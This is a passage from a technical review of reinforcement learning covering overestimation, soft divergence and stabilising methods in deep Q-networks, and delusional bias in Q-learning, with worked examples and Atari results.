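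The bias can also differ between states because the actions' values are closer together in some states than in others. In the two-state example of Ren and colleagues, if both actions in the second state give the same reward, ordinary Q-learning with the same noise overestimates that state's value by a third of a point per backup. The error accumulates until the value reaches 133 instead of 100. Leaving the first state then looks about as good as staying, so the agent stays only 60% of the time. The first state's learned value settles at about 133.5, while the agent's expected return from there is about 100 and the best possible return is 110.

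The average gap between predictions and returns cannot reveal this kind of error, because errors of opposite sign cancel. *Start Classifying* (2026) gives an example from language models, where a value network estimates how likely an unfinished answer is to turn out correct. The paper compared these estimates with the outcomes of 256 sampled continuations and found that a network trained with squared error was too optimistic about answers that were likely to fail and too pessimistic about answers that were likely to succeed. This training takes no maximum over actions, so the errors had another source, but they affected learning in a similar way. Because the network overrated failing answers, the rare continuations that succeeded received less credit.

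## Unrealistic values in deep Q-networks

The classic examples of values growing without limit are tiny tasks with hand-picked features, so they don't show how often this happens with a neural network in a real game. Van Hasselt and colleagues measured this on Atari in 2018, in the same paper that modified the two-state chain.

### A limit no true value can exceed

Nobody knows $Q^*$ for an Atari game, but the training set-up bounds it. Training clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 and used a discount of 0.99. An agent that received a reward of 1 at every step forever would have a discounted return of 100, so an estimate of 150 cannot be the return of any policy. Van Hasselt and colleagues call an estimate outside the range from −100 to 100 a soft divergence, whereas unbounded growth would eventually produce numbers too large for the computer to represent.

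The test misses many errors. If a perfect player could score only once every 50 steps, the largest possible value would be about 2.5, so an estimate of 50 would be 20 times too high without counting as soft divergence. The test is stricter in another respect. It uses the largest estimate in each stretch of training, so one value above the threshold is enough to flag a run.

The study varied four parts of the algorithm:

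- **Target.** Four versions differed in which network picked the next action and which supplied its value.
- **Bootstrap length.** The target contained 1, 3 or 10 observed rewards before the bootstrapped estimate.
- **Network size.** There were four sizes, each with two convolutional layers and one hidden layer.
- **Replay.** Some agents drew uniformly from the replay buffer. Others used prioritised replay, which favours transitions with large recent TD errors and so makes the data more off-policy. It came in three strengths, each with and without a correction that partly offsets the skew.

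This makes 336 settings. Van Hasselt and colleagues ran each setting three times on each of 57 games, for more than 57,000 runs of about 20 million frames each.

### How often the networks exceeded the limit

No run showed unbounded divergence, but soft divergence was common. Its frequency depended heavily on the target:

| Target | Picks the next action | Supplies its value | Runs with soft divergence |
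|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | current network | current network | 61% |
| Inverse double Q-learning | older copy | current network | 33% |
| Target Q-learning | older copy | older copy | below 33% |
| Double Q-learning | current network | older copy | about 10% |

Inverse double Q-learning is meant to separate two causes. Like double Q-learning, it reduces overestimation, but it still bootstraps from the network being trained. The fall from 61% to 33% therefore suggests that reducing overestimation helps, and the further fall to about 10% suggests that bootstrapping from a frozen copy has a steadying effect.

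The other three factors also mattered:

| Change | Q-learning | Double Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 observed reward in the target to 10 | 94% to 21% | also fell |
| From small to larger networks | 53% to 67% | about 10% throughout |
| From uniform to strongly prioritised replay | 52% to 77% | 2% to 23% |

Using ten observed rewards in the target would not stop the two-state chain from diverging, because that takes 69. Ten rewards help far more on Atari, probably because screens ten steps apart look less alike than consecutive ones, so updating the value of one changes the value of the other less.

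Van Hasselt and colleagues expected larger networks to be more stable because they can behave more like a table. With Q-learning, the larger networks were less stable. Extra capacity lets a network give two similar screens different values, but evidently does not make it do so early in training.

Prioritised replay made soft divergence more frequent for every target in these runs, and correcting for the skewed sampling lowered the rate by at most ten percentage points. The increase contradicts the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), which lists prioritised replay among the ways to mitigate divergence.

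Many estimates rose above a million and then fell back below 100, like those in the modified two-state chain. Achiam and colleagues point out that data are scarcest at the start of training, when more of each target depends on initial guesses.

### Large values and good scores

For each setting, van Hasselt and colleagues compared the largest value estimate with the score as a percentage of a human tester's, using the median of each across the 57 games. Settings whose values stayed within the limit usually scored higher. This is a correlation, and a setting that hampers learning could cause both bad play and large values.

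Under some settings, Q-learning agents learned values around 1,000, at least ten times any possible return, but still played reasonably well. Van Hasselt and colleagues infer that the errors in these cases roughly preserved the ranking of actions. The values of such a network can therefore guide the choice of actions even though they are useless for forecasting reward.

The best-scoring setting combined the plain Q-learning target, which was the most prone to soft divergence overall, with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform replay. Its score in the median game was about 75% of the human tester's. The larger networks scored best even though they had more soft divergence. Avoiding impossible values often goes together with playing well, but these results show that they are separate goals.

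The study covers only early training, with runs a tenth as long as those in the Double DQN tests. Even the "extra-large" network had only 64 channels in its second layer and 512 hidden units, and the agents made one gradient step for every four actions. The study found no unbounded divergence under these conditions, but later experiments under other conditions gave different results.

### Wrong values below the limit

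In *Approximating two value functions instead of one*, Sabatelli, Louppe and colleagues (2019) compared value estimates during training with the average discounted return of the fully trained agent. On Pong, DQN's estimates rose steeply and then came back toward the return. On Enduro, a racing game, they kept rising away from it. Double DQN corrected the error in this study, but not in the wider tests by Nagarajan and colleagues.

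Sabatelli and colleagues also changed the source of the targets. Their algorithm, DQV, trains one network to estimate state values and uses those estimates to compute the targets for a second network, which estimates action values. The action values then no longer bootstrap from themselves, although the state values still do. DQV's estimates stayed closer to the returns than DQN's. An off-policy version, DQV-Max, still overestimated the returns on Enduro, but its estimates levelled off.

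A different loop starts from reward. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, describe it for a transition that brings a positive reward. The network raises the value of the action just taken. Because the next screen looks similar and each action has its own output, the value of the same action rises there too. The maximum in the target then tends to pick that action, and the target goes up again. If the agent replays the transition indefinitely and the two values move together, they approach

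$$\frac{r}{1-\gamma}$$

With a reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, this value is 100, even if the reward came only once. An agent in this loop could predict a point at every step forever without crossing the soft-divergence limit. The error here comes from a real reward rather than from the initial guess, as it does in the zero-reward chain.

The evidence comes from the game Alien, where the action picked for the target matched the action just taken much more often than it would by chance. That fits the account, but an agent that sensibly keeps moving in one direction would also produce many matches.

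Their remedy prevents the target from using the same action again after a positive reward. It clearly improved scores on Alien but made little difference on the other three games tested, where agents without it sometimes did slightly better. The rule can also introduce an error. Suppose a single state has one action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 0, and both return to that state. The rewarded action's true value is 100, but under this rule its target must use the other action, so its learned value settles at about 50.

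Chen, Wang and colleagues also cap each target using the discounted returns of trajectories that follow the greedy policy. Unlike a fixed limit of 100, this cap depends on reward the agent can collect. It does not prevent values from being too low.

### A loss that cannot rise

Wang and Ueda (2021), in *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm*, saw DQN's loss diverge on the Atari game Space Invaders. In one experiment they randomly discarded half of the agent's transitions, so the target often used a state whose value the agent never trained. They also replaced DQN's usual loss, which limits the effect of large errors, with squared error. In another experiment, the replay buffer overwrote old transitions at random instead of dropping the oldest first, which keeps more old data and makes training more off-policy.

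The C-DQN algorithm computes two squared errors for every transition. The first is the squared gap between the estimate and the target from the frozen copy, as in DQN. The second, the squared Bellman error, uses a target from the current network instead. The loss is the larger of the two.

When the algorithm refreshes the frozen copy, both errors equal the Bellman error. The loss before the refresh was at least that large, so the refresh cannot increase it. DQN can diverge only if its loss rises across refreshes, and C-DQN prevents this on a fixed dataset as long as training between refreshes keeps lowering the loss.

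This guarantee does not ensure correct values, as the two-state chain with zero reward shows. Suppose the agent trains only on state 1, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a weight of 1 in both networks. Raising the weight moves the estimate toward the frozen target of 1.98 but increases the Bellman error, and lowering it does the reverse. The two errors are equal at a weight of 1, so the loss is smallest there and the weight doesn't change. The same happens at any other starting weight, so the values no longer grow, but they stay at the initial guess.

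On Atari, C-DQN learned stably in the conditions where DQN failed, and learned only slightly more slowly when half the data was missing. Its stability also allowed discount factors as high as 0.9998. On Skiing, where penalties for missed gates arrive only at the end of the run, it scored −3,697, against −29,751 for DQN in the same set-up and −4,337 for a human player.

When outcomes are random, C-DQN inherits some of the bias that comes from estimating the Bellman error with a single sample. Wang and Ueda tested it on a simulated task in which a canoeist must paddle close to a waterfall in turbulent water without going over. C-DQN's values and performance both fell between those of DQN and pure Bellman-error minimisation, and it performed only slightly worse than DQN.

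### Many updates on little data

Data collection is slow on robots, so researchers often take many gradient steps for each step in the environment. Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) studied what this does to soft actor-critic, an algorithm for continuous movements, in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*. Its critic network estimates action values much as a deep Q-network does, and a second network chooses the actions.

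The researchers collected 1,000 random transitions on a simulated finger-spinning task, then trained the agent for up to 100,000 updates without new data. Its value estimates rose drastically, even for the state-action pairs in the data. More updates led to larger values and a longer delay before the agent learned the task. Ordinary overfitting would have produced accurate values for the pairs the network had seen, so the researchers looked for another cause.

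A suspected cause of the divergence is that the critic first overrates actions missing from the data. These estimates would then enter the targets and cause large gradients, which the optimiser's momentum would amplify. In support of this explanation, a penalty that kept the policy close to the recorded actions greatly reduced the divergence but did not eliminate it. The standard algorithm already takes the lower of two critics' estimates to counter overestimation, but this did not prevent the divergence.

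Their fix rescales the critic's last layer of features to length 1 before multiplying them by the final weights. An estimate can then be no larger than the length of the final weight vector, whatever the earlier layers do. In the two-state chain, this would turn the features 1 and 2 into 1 and 1. The target for state 1 would be $0.99w$ instead of $1.98w$, and the values would shrink toward zero. In such a small example, though, the agent can no longer tell the two states apart.

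With this normalisation, the critic's values were still plausible after 100,000 updates. Rewards in the task lie between 0 and 1 and episodes last 1,000 steps, so at a discount of 0.99 the average value should be roughly a tenth of the undiscounted return. The critic's average matched this, though individual estimates could still be wrong. On difficult tasks with a simulated dog, the standard algorithm did no better than random even with periodic resets of its networks, while the normalised version learned well. Problems remained at the highest update ratios, some of them in the network that chooses actions.

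### Normalisation in place of a target network

Layer normalisation shifts and rescales a network layer's activations for each input so that their overall size stays fixed. In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) prove that this technique can make TD learning converge without a target network or a replay buffer, even off-policy.

A linear agent with one weight shows why feature size matters. Its estimates diverge when $A$, the average of $\phi(\phi - \gamma\phi')$, is negative, and in the two-state chain $A$ can be as low as −0.98. If no feature exceeds 1 in magnitude, $A$ cannot fall below $-\gamma^2/4$, or about −0.245, for any data. A penalty on the final weights with a coefficient just above $\gamma^2/4$ then guarantees stability. Gallici and colleagues derive the same bound for a network with layer normalisation, and show that the extra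 instability due to the network's curvature disappears as the layer gets wider.

A penalty this large would lower the value in the one-state loop from 100 to about 4. Gallici and colleagues recommend using penalties sparingly. They needed one only for Baird's star, where normalisation provided most of the stability, and used normalisation alone everywhere else, so the theorem does not strictly cover their successful agents.

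Their algorithm, PQN, trains on fresh experience from many copies of the game running in parallel, which keeps the data closer to the current policy than a million-frame buffer would. Its targets average returns of several lengths. It played at or above human level in 40 of the 57 Atari games and matched the median score of Rainbow, a much more complicated descendant of DQN, in about a fiftieth of the computing time. Removing normalisation or using one-step targets each made it markedly worse on a ten-game subset. PQN's stability therefore depends partly on weaker generalisation between states and partly on newer data, and its good scores also depend on more observed reward in the targets.

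### Values as classification

*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) keeps the bootstrapped target but changes how the network represents and fits it. The designer fixes a range of values and divides it into bins. The network outputs a probability for each bin, and the action value is the probability-weighted average of the bin centres. Training also turns each target into probabilities over the bins. A target of 7.3 could become 70% on bin 7 and 30% on bin 8. The best-performing version, HL-Gauss, spreads each target over about six neighbouring bins. The loss is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

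An estimate can never leave the chosen range, so a suitable range makes soft divergence impossible. The values can still be wrong. If the range ended at 10, the estimate for the one-state loop, whose true value is 100, would settle at 10.

The range does not explain the gains. Farebrother and colleagues trained networks with the same bins but with squared error, and these did no better than ordinary DQN, so the improvement came from the cross-entropy loss. *XQC* (2025) gives one reason. The gradient of squared error with respect to the prediction grows with the error, so one wildly wrong target can cause a very large update. With cross-entropy, that gradient has a fixed upper limit, so a bad bootstrapped estimate still enters the target but cannot move the network as far in one step.

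In 200-million-frame runs on 60 Atari games, DQN with HL-Gauss scored substantially higher than DQN with squared error. It also degraded less when the experimenters added noise to the rewards or trained for longer on a fixed dataset. The advantage vanished without the randomness that Atari experiments usually add to the agent's actions, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from handling noisy targets. On many variants of Asteroids, squared error did significantly worse as the network grew to 44 million weights, while HL-Gauss improved slightly. *Start Classifying* uses the same construction to train value networks for language models.

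These comparisons measure scores, so they give only indirect evidence about how accurate the values are. *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) proves that the average absolute error of the values is more effective than the average squared error at controlling how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one, and that cross-entropy losses are better aligned with the absolute error. Squared error gives a single estimate that is off by 10 the same weight as a hundred estimates that are off by 1, although the hundred may affect many more decisions. The paper's supporting experiments used linear agents.

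## Delusional bias in Q-learning

Sharing weights across states limits both the values a network can output and which actions can be greedy at the same time in different states. With a table, any action can be greedy in a state regardless of which actions are greedy elsewhere, but in a network, the weights that make one action greedy in one state may prevent a particular action from being greedy in the next. The Q-learning target takes the best action in each next state separately, even when no single setting of the weights makes all of those actions greedy.

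Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018), in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*, called the resulting error delusional bias. Each setting $w$ of the weights has one greedy policy,

$$\pi_w(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a;w)$$

and the admissible policy class is the set of greedy policies that some setting of the weights can express. Delusional bias arises whenever a target rests on action choices that no single policy in this class makes together.

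### Four states and two weights

The main example in "Non-delusional Q-learning and Value-iteration" has four states and two actions, called "stop" and "continue" here. Episodes start in state 1 and there is no discounting. Continuing moves the agent to the next state, and continuing from state 4 gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. Stopping ends the episode with no reward, except in state 1, where it gives a reward of 0.3 and has a 0.1 probability of moving the agent to state 4 instead of ending the episode. The best plan is to continue four times, for a total reward of 2.

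The agent has two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$. The table gives each estimate as a function of the weights, along with the optimal action value and the estimates at two particular settings of the weights.

| State and action | Estimate | $Q^*$ | At (−2, 0.5) | At (−0.235, 0.279) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stop | $w_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.279 |
| 1, continue | $0.8\,w_1$ | 2 | −1.6 | −0.188 |
| 2, stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
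| 2, continue | $0.8\,w_1$ | 2 | −1.6 | −0.188 |
| 3, stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, continue | $-w_1$ | 2 | 2 | 0.235 |
| 4, stop | $w_2$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.279 |
| 4, continue | $-w_1$ | 2 | 2 | 0.235 |

Continuing is greedy in state 2 only if $w_1$ is positive, and in state 3 only if $w_1$ is negative. No weights satisfy both conditions, so the best policy overall is not admissible. With two actions in each of four states, there are 16 policies, and only eight are admissible if ties go to stopping. Starting from state 1, each of these eight earns 0, 0.3 or 0.5. The best one stops in state 1 and continues if it lands in state 4, which earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. The weights (−2, 0.5) make this policy greedy.

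Q-learning does not find this policy. Lu and colleagues have the agent take its greedy action half the time, so it chooses each of the two actions with equal probability, and the weights settle at about (−0.235, 0.279). The greedy agent then stops in state 1. When it lands in state 4, it stops again because 0.279 is more than 0.235, giving up a guaranteed reward of 2. The greedy agent earns 0.3.

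Several updates move $w_1$ in opposite directions. Continuing from state 4 gives a reward of 2, but its estimated value is only 0.235, so this update lowers $w_1$. In state 2, the target for continuing is 0.235, the best value in state 3, while the estimate is −0.188. The resulting TD error of +0.42 raises $w_1$. Weighted by how often each state-action pair occurs in the data, this increase cancels more than half of the decrease from the real reward.

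Raising $w_1$ also lowers the target that causes the increase. The target for state 2 is high only because continuing looks good in state 3, which requires a negative $w_1$. If $w_1$ rose above zero, continuing would be greedy in state 2, but the agent would then stop in state 3, and the correct target for state 2 would be 0.

Suppose instead that the target for continuing from state 2 had to assume a choice in state 3 that some admissible policy combines with it. The only such choice is to stop, so the target is 0. With this one change, the weights converge to about (−0.308, 0.282). Continuing now looks better in state 4, and the agent earns 0.5. Without the change, no fixed point has that policy. The weights would have to be about (−0.228, 0.275), where stopping looks better in state 4 again. (The paper's appendix prints a different pair here, which belongs to the same task with both rewards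 set to 1. The conclusion is the same.)

The corrected agent still estimates a sure reward of 2 at 0.308, so consistent targets repaired its policy without making its values accurate.

### Overestimation and approximation error

The order of training can make the bias much worse. Suppose the agent trains on transitions from state 4 until its weights settle, then on those from state 3, then state 2, then state 1. The first batch sets $w_1$ to −2, so continuing has a value of 2 in states 3 and 4. The batch from state 2 uses that 2 as its target and moves $w_1$ to 2.5, because 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. In the batch from state 1, the target and the estimate are both 2, so $w_1$ doesn't change. The greedy agent continues from states 1 and 2. In state 3, continuing now has a value of −2.5, so the agent stops and earns 0, although it predicted 2.

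The value 2 is exactly $Q^*$ for continuing from state 1, so this error does not come from the maximum picking out a noisy overestimate. An optimal policy would collect that 2, but no policy this agent can represent would. Double Q-learning removes the bias from noisy estimates, so it does not fix this error. Lu and colleagues worked out its fixed points for a deterministic task in which Q-learning has delusional bias, and found none that Q-learning did not already have.

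Delusional bias can also occur without approximate values. Suppose the agent stores all eight values in a table but must choose its actions according to one of the eight admissible policies. Q-learning would fill the table with $Q^*$, including a value of 2 for continuing from state 1, even though no admissible policy earns more than 0.5.

Approximation error can also lead Q-learning to a worse policy when the best policy is admissible. If continuing from state 2 has its own weight, $w_3$, the agent can express the best plan, for example with weights (−2, −3, 2). Yet with the same coin-flip data, Q-learning settles at about (−0.225, 0.279, 0.225), where the agent stops in state 1 and earns 0.3. The weight $w_1$ is still shared between state 1, where it must be positive for an accurate value, and states 3 and 4, where it must be negative.

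The two errors are less distinct than Lu and colleagues suggest when they say that the failure in their example is not due to approximation error. An action value allows the first action to depart from the policy. If an agent following the best admissible policy continued from state 2 by accident, it would go on through states 3 and 4 and collect 2, so 2 is a correct action value for continuing from state 2. This target does harm because one shared weight has to represent it together with the values in states 3 and 4. A consistent target excludes it because no admissible policy can choose to continue from state 2 and then collect the 2.

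### Divergence and cycling

Delusional targets can also make values grow without limit. Another of their examples has two states, where action 1 always leads to state 1, action 2 always leads to state 2, and every reward is zero. The values depend on a single weight $w$. In state 1, both actions have the same value, proportional to $w$, and ties go to action 1 when $w$ is positive. In state 2, the values are proportional to $w$ for action 1 and $3w$ for action 2. The agent always stays in its current state if $w$ is positive and always switches if $w$ is negative, so no admissible policy moves from state 1 to state 2 and then stays there.

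The target for moving from state 1 to state 2 assumes this impossible combination. With a discount near 1, the target is close to $3w$ and the estimate is $w$, so the update raises the weight. The agent makes this move only when it explores, but if it explores on 10% of steps and $\gamma$ is above about 0.979, the weight still grows on average at every update. If the target were consistent, an agent that had switched to state 2 would have to switch back. The target would then be $\gamma w$, slightly below the estimate, and the weight would shrink to its correct value of zero. The deadly triad also accounts for the growth, since the agent bootstraps, shares a weight and trains on exploratory moves. Lu and colleagues trace the growth specifically to the inconsistent target.

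Weights can also cycle. Suppose continuing from state 1 leads to state 2, continuing from state 2 gives a reward of 2, and quitting is worth 0 in either state. A single weight $w$ gives continuing a value of $2w$ in state 1 and $-2w$ in state 2, and the learning rate stays at 0.25. An update from state 2 sets $w$ to −1, which correctly values continuing there at 2. The next update, from state 1, uses that 2 as its target and sets $w$ to +1, which changes the value in state 2 to −2. If the updates keep alternating, $w$ switches between −1 and +1 forever. Agents can also oscillate between policies through a separate mechanism, in which their behaviour changes the data they train on.

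### The discounting paradox

An agent trained with a shorter horizon can also do better on a long-horizon measure. Lu and colleagues call this the discounting paradox, and their smallest example has two steps. In the first step, action 1 gives a reward of 0.9 and action 2 gives 1. If the agent chose action 1, then in the second step action 1 gives 1 and action 2 gives 1.2. If it chose action 2, both actions give 1 in the second step. The best plan is action 1 and then action 2, for a total of 2.1.

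The agent estimates an action's value by adding a number for the state to a number for the action, so the same action is greedy in every state. Its greedy policy can therefore take action 1 twice, earning 1.9, or action 2 twice, earning 2. With exploration on 10% of steps, an agent trained with $\gamma = 0$ learns to take action 2 and earns 2. An agent trained with $\gamma = 1$, the discount used to judge both agents, learns to take action 1 and earns 1.9. Its training target for taking action 1 first includes the 1.2 it could earn by taking action 2 next, but a greedy policy that prefers action 1 in every state cannot take action 2.

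The loss here is only 5%. In a three-step version, Lu and colleagues make the far-sighted agent's return an arbitrarily small fraction of the short-sighted agent's. They also built a case in which a far-sighted agent does better than a short-sighted one on a short-sighted measure.

They then looked for the paradox on Atari by training DQN on Pong, Qbert, Space Invaders and Seaquest with nine discounts from 0.95 to 0.99, restarting each game five times. They scored every trained agent under the same nine discounts, under 0.995 and without discounting. In each game, the agent trained with the evaluation discount did not always score best. On Space Invaders, training with 0.9667 gave an undiscounted score about 30% higher than training with 0.9889. On Seaquest, the two smallest discounts gave the best policies across a range of measures.

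These results are consistent with delusional bias, but other effects could also explain them. A discount closer to 1 also makes divergence more likely, lets overestimation accumulate over more steps and slows the decay of initial errors. Any of these would favour a smaller training discount. Lu and colleagues report that discounts above 0.99 tended to cause divergence in their set-up.

### Recording what each value assumes

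To remove the bias, an agent has to keep track of which choices each value depends on. Lu and colleagues do this with information sets, which are sets of weight settings, each stored with the value that holds if the agent's weights belong to that set. One state-action pair can have several information sets.

Policy-class value iteration uses them in a version of the sweeps that solve a tabular task:

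1. Give every state-action pair one information set, containing all possible weights, with a value of 0.
2. Back up each pair by adding its reward to the discounted values of its next states. Do this for every combination of the next states' information sets, and keep only the weights that belong to all the sets in the combination.
3. Discard any combination that leaves no weights.
4. For each action, also keep a restricted list that contains only weights for which that action is greedy. Later backups use these lists.
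5. Repeat until neither the sets nor the values change. Then take the highest value at the start state, and choose any weights from its information set.

The backup contains no maximum. The algorithm carries the value of every possible choice backward and picks the best only at the end, when it knows which choices are compatible. In the four-state task, working back from state 4, the restricted lists are:

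| State | Assumed choices | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | continue | 2 |
| 4 | stop | 0 |
| 3 | continue, and continue in 4 | 2 |
| 3 | continue, and stop in 4 | 0 |
| 3 | stop | 0 |
| 2 | continue, and continue in 3 | none: no weights do both |
| 2 | continue, and stop in 3 | 0 |
| 2 | stop | 0 |
| 1 | continue | 0 |
| 1 | stop, and stop in 4 | 0.3 |
| 1 | stop, and continue in 4 | 0.5 |

The value of 2 propagates back to state 3 but not to state 2, because that would require $w_1$ to be both positive and negative. The best remaining value at the start is 0.5, and (−2, 0.5) is one of the settings that achieve it.

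Lu and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to the exact action values of every admissible policy and returns the best policy in the class. A sampled version, policy-class Q-learning, has the same guarantees under the usual conditions on exploration and learning rates. Both algorithms store their values in tables, so the weights restrict the policy without distorting the values.

The best weights in this task, (−2, 0.5), have a squared Bellman error about 13 times that of the weights Q-learning converges to, averaged over the coin-flip data. Selecting the weights with the lower Bellman error would therefore give the worse policy.

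### How many policies there are to track

Keeping every combination of choices sounds hopeless, because 100 states with two actions allow $2^{100}$ policies. The bound on the work comes from the VC dimension, a standard measure of capacity. It is the largest number of yes-or-no questions that a class of functions can answer in every possible combination. The questions here have the form "does the network prefer action $a$ to action $a'$ in state $s$?". With $n$ states, $m$ actions and VC dimension $d$, the number of admissible policies is at most

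$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{\binom{m}{2}\,n}{i}$$

For the four-state task, where $d = 2$, this gives 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 policies, while the actual number is eight. For 100 states and the same two weights, it gives 5,051. The number of policies and the running time both grow polynomially with the number of states.

The degree of the polynomial is proportional to $d$. For a linear agent, $d$ is the number of weights. For a typical network with $W$ weights in $L$ layers, $d$ can be on the order of $W L \log W$. The standard Atari network has about 1.7 million weights. The running time is polynomial only if $d$ stays fixed as the task grows.

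The algorithm also needs an oracle, a procedure that decides whether any weights make a given list of choices greedy and returns such weights if they exist. For linear agents, the oracle solves a system of linear inequalities, which is fast. The problem is NP-hard for neural networks, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

Lu and colleagues tested the algorithms on small grids where the agent started in one corner and the other three held rewards, with the largest diagonally opposite the start. They gave a linear agent four random features on a 4-by-4 grid and five on a 5-by-5 grid, and ran each test with ten sets of features. Ordinary value iteration and Q-learning produced policies worth nothing in nine of the ten trials on the smaller grid and in all ten on the larger. Policy-class value iteration found policies with values comparable to the best possible, and policy-class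 Q-learning did about as well. So the random features could express good policies that the ordinary methods failed to find. Four or five random features are a severe restriction, though, so the results are weak evidence of how often delusional bias affects a large network.

### ConQUR

Su, Ooi and colleagues (2020), in *ConQUR*, adapted these ideas to deep networks. They replaced the oracle with a penalty. Whenever the agent computes a target, it records the action $\sigma(s')$ that the target assumed in the next state. During later training, it adds to the loss

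$$\lambda \sum_{s'} \sum_{a'} \max\big(0,\; Q(s',a';w) - Q(s',\sigma(s');w)\big)$$

which is zero if every assumed action is still greedy and grows as other actions overtake it. In the example with ordered batches, the target for state 2 assumed that the agent would continue from state 3. Raising $w_1$ to 2.5 to fit that target makes stopping in state 3 better by 2.5, so the penalty discourages the change.

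The full method also keeps several candidate networks, because a penalty can commit an agent to poor early choices. Each candidate has its own record of assumed actions. At intervals, the best candidates each produce four successors, whose targets assume actions drawn at random, with high-valued actions more likely. Between these intervals, every candidate trains with the ordinary maximum and the penalty. Su and colleagues keep 16 candidates and rank them by loss.

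They first tested the penalty alone on 19 Atari games, recording assumed actions only for the current batch. They tried five values of $\lambda$ with both DQN and Double DQN. With the best $\lambda$ for each game, their table shows higher scores in 15 games for DQN and 17 for Double DQN. But choosing the best of five settings after seeing the scores favours the penalty. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.5, the penalty beat each baseline in 11 of the 19 games. If wins and losses were equally likely, a result at least that good would occur about a third of the time.

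Su and colleagues tested the full method on 59 games. They started from DQN agents that had already trained for 200 million frames, froze every layer except the last, and retrained that layer on 4 million more frames. Scores rose by 189% on average over the original agents, though a few games dominate this average. The score on Venture, for example, rose 35-fold. The gains can't have come from learning better features, because the layers that compute the features were frozen.

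Some of the gain came from the extra training and from having 16 candidates to choose from. To measure that part, Su and colleagues also retrained 16 ordinary copies of the last layer in the same way but without the penalty.

| ConQUR compared with 16 ordinary copies | Games |
|---|---|
| At least 10% better | 16 |
| 1% to 10% better | 19 |
| Within 1% | 16 |
| More than 1% worse | 8 |

ConQUR's average advantage over this baseline was 24.5%, or 19.6% when both methods had eight candidates. On Elevator Action, where the original agent scored 0, ConQUR scored 24.67 and the ordinary copies scored 28.67, so the gain in that game did not come from consistency.

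An improvement over the baselines is weaker evidence of delusional bias than Su and colleagues claim. They argue that any improvement strongly suggests the baselines had the bias, because the method targets it, but the method could also help in other ways. Its penalty discourages changes to recent greedy choices, which could steady training even if all the choices were compatible, and its random draws make the candidates more diverse. The experiments did not measure how often the targets assumed incompatible actions.

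### Whether larger networks avoid the problem

Lu and colleagues claim that more expressive networks, larger training sets and more computation do not resolve delusional bias. Their argument again uses the VC dimension, which is finite for any fixed network. A network with VC dimension $d$ always has some set of $d+1$ choices that it can't make together. This is correct, but it shows only that such a set exists. The choices in it may involve states the agent never visits or actions that hardly affect its return. A large network could therefore express every combination of choices that matters in its data, even if it can't express millions of other policies.

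The last layer of the Atari network has 512 inputs and a separate set of weights for each action. If 512 screens produce linearly independent inputs to this layer, its weights alone can make any action greedy on each screen. A batch of 32 transitions would then never contain incompatible greedy actions, although a replay buffer of a million could. In practice, conflicts may arise with fewer screens, because similar screens produce nearly identical inputs, and giving them different greedy actions could require extreme weights that training is unlikely to reach.

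A target network also limits the problem. Between refreshes, DQN computes all its targets using the greedy actions of one frozen copy, so, as Su and colleagues point out, a single setting of the weights chooses all those actions. Incompatible choices can still build up across refreshes, because the copy's values were learned from targets computed with earlier copies. Double DQN chooses actions with the current network, which changes at every step, so its choices can conflict even between refreshes. Yet Double DQN usually plays better than DQN, so on Atari the benefit of reducing overestimation seems to outweigh the harm from any extra delusion.

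Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, tested the effect of network capacity on tiny tasks. Their agent chooses between two paths, and a network with two hidden units can learn accurate values for the states on either path but not on both. In the hardest task, DQN with two hidden units settled on values that favour the worse path in 23 of 30 runs, and in the other seven its preference kept changing. With four hidden units it learned the better path, though slowly. The failure resembles delusional bias, but Young and Sutton produced similar failures without bootstrapping, so incompatible targets cannot be the whole cause.

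Young and Sutton note that an Atari game occupies 2 to 4 kilobytes, while a network with a million weights takes up about 4,000 kilobytes, so an agent may well have enough capacity on Atari. But they expect agents in more complex settings to face worlds much larger than they can represent. On that view, whether delusional bias matters depends on the size of the network relative to the task, and results from Atari could understate the bias.

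Few researchers have tested the question since. *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (Wagenbach and Sabatelli, 2022) lists Lu and colleagues' bias among the known problems of Q-learning but studies overestimation. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "delusion" for a different fault, in which planning agents pursue states that exist only in their model of the world. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* describes self-reinforcing targets in the game Alien, but these come from generalisation between similar screens and do not require incompatible choices. No published study appears to measure how often a large deep Q-network's targets assume actions that the network could not take together.

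### Learning from policies the agent can follow

Policy-gradient methods avoid the assumption that causes delusional bias. They adjust a policy's weights directly to increase the return, and they evaluate only policies that the agent can follow. In the four-state task, an agent trained this way would never count the reward of 2 toward the value of state 1, because none of its policies collects that reward.

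*PC-PG* (Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the advantage. At the start, going left gives a reward of 0.5 and leads to a state with no further reward. Going right leads into a deep tree of states whose features can be arbitrarily misleading. The features on the left are accurate and share no weights with those in the tree. Suppose the tree is worth less than 0.5, but its features lead a bootstrapping agent to value it at more than 0.5. The agent can copy that value back to the start with no Bellman error there, and it then goes right.

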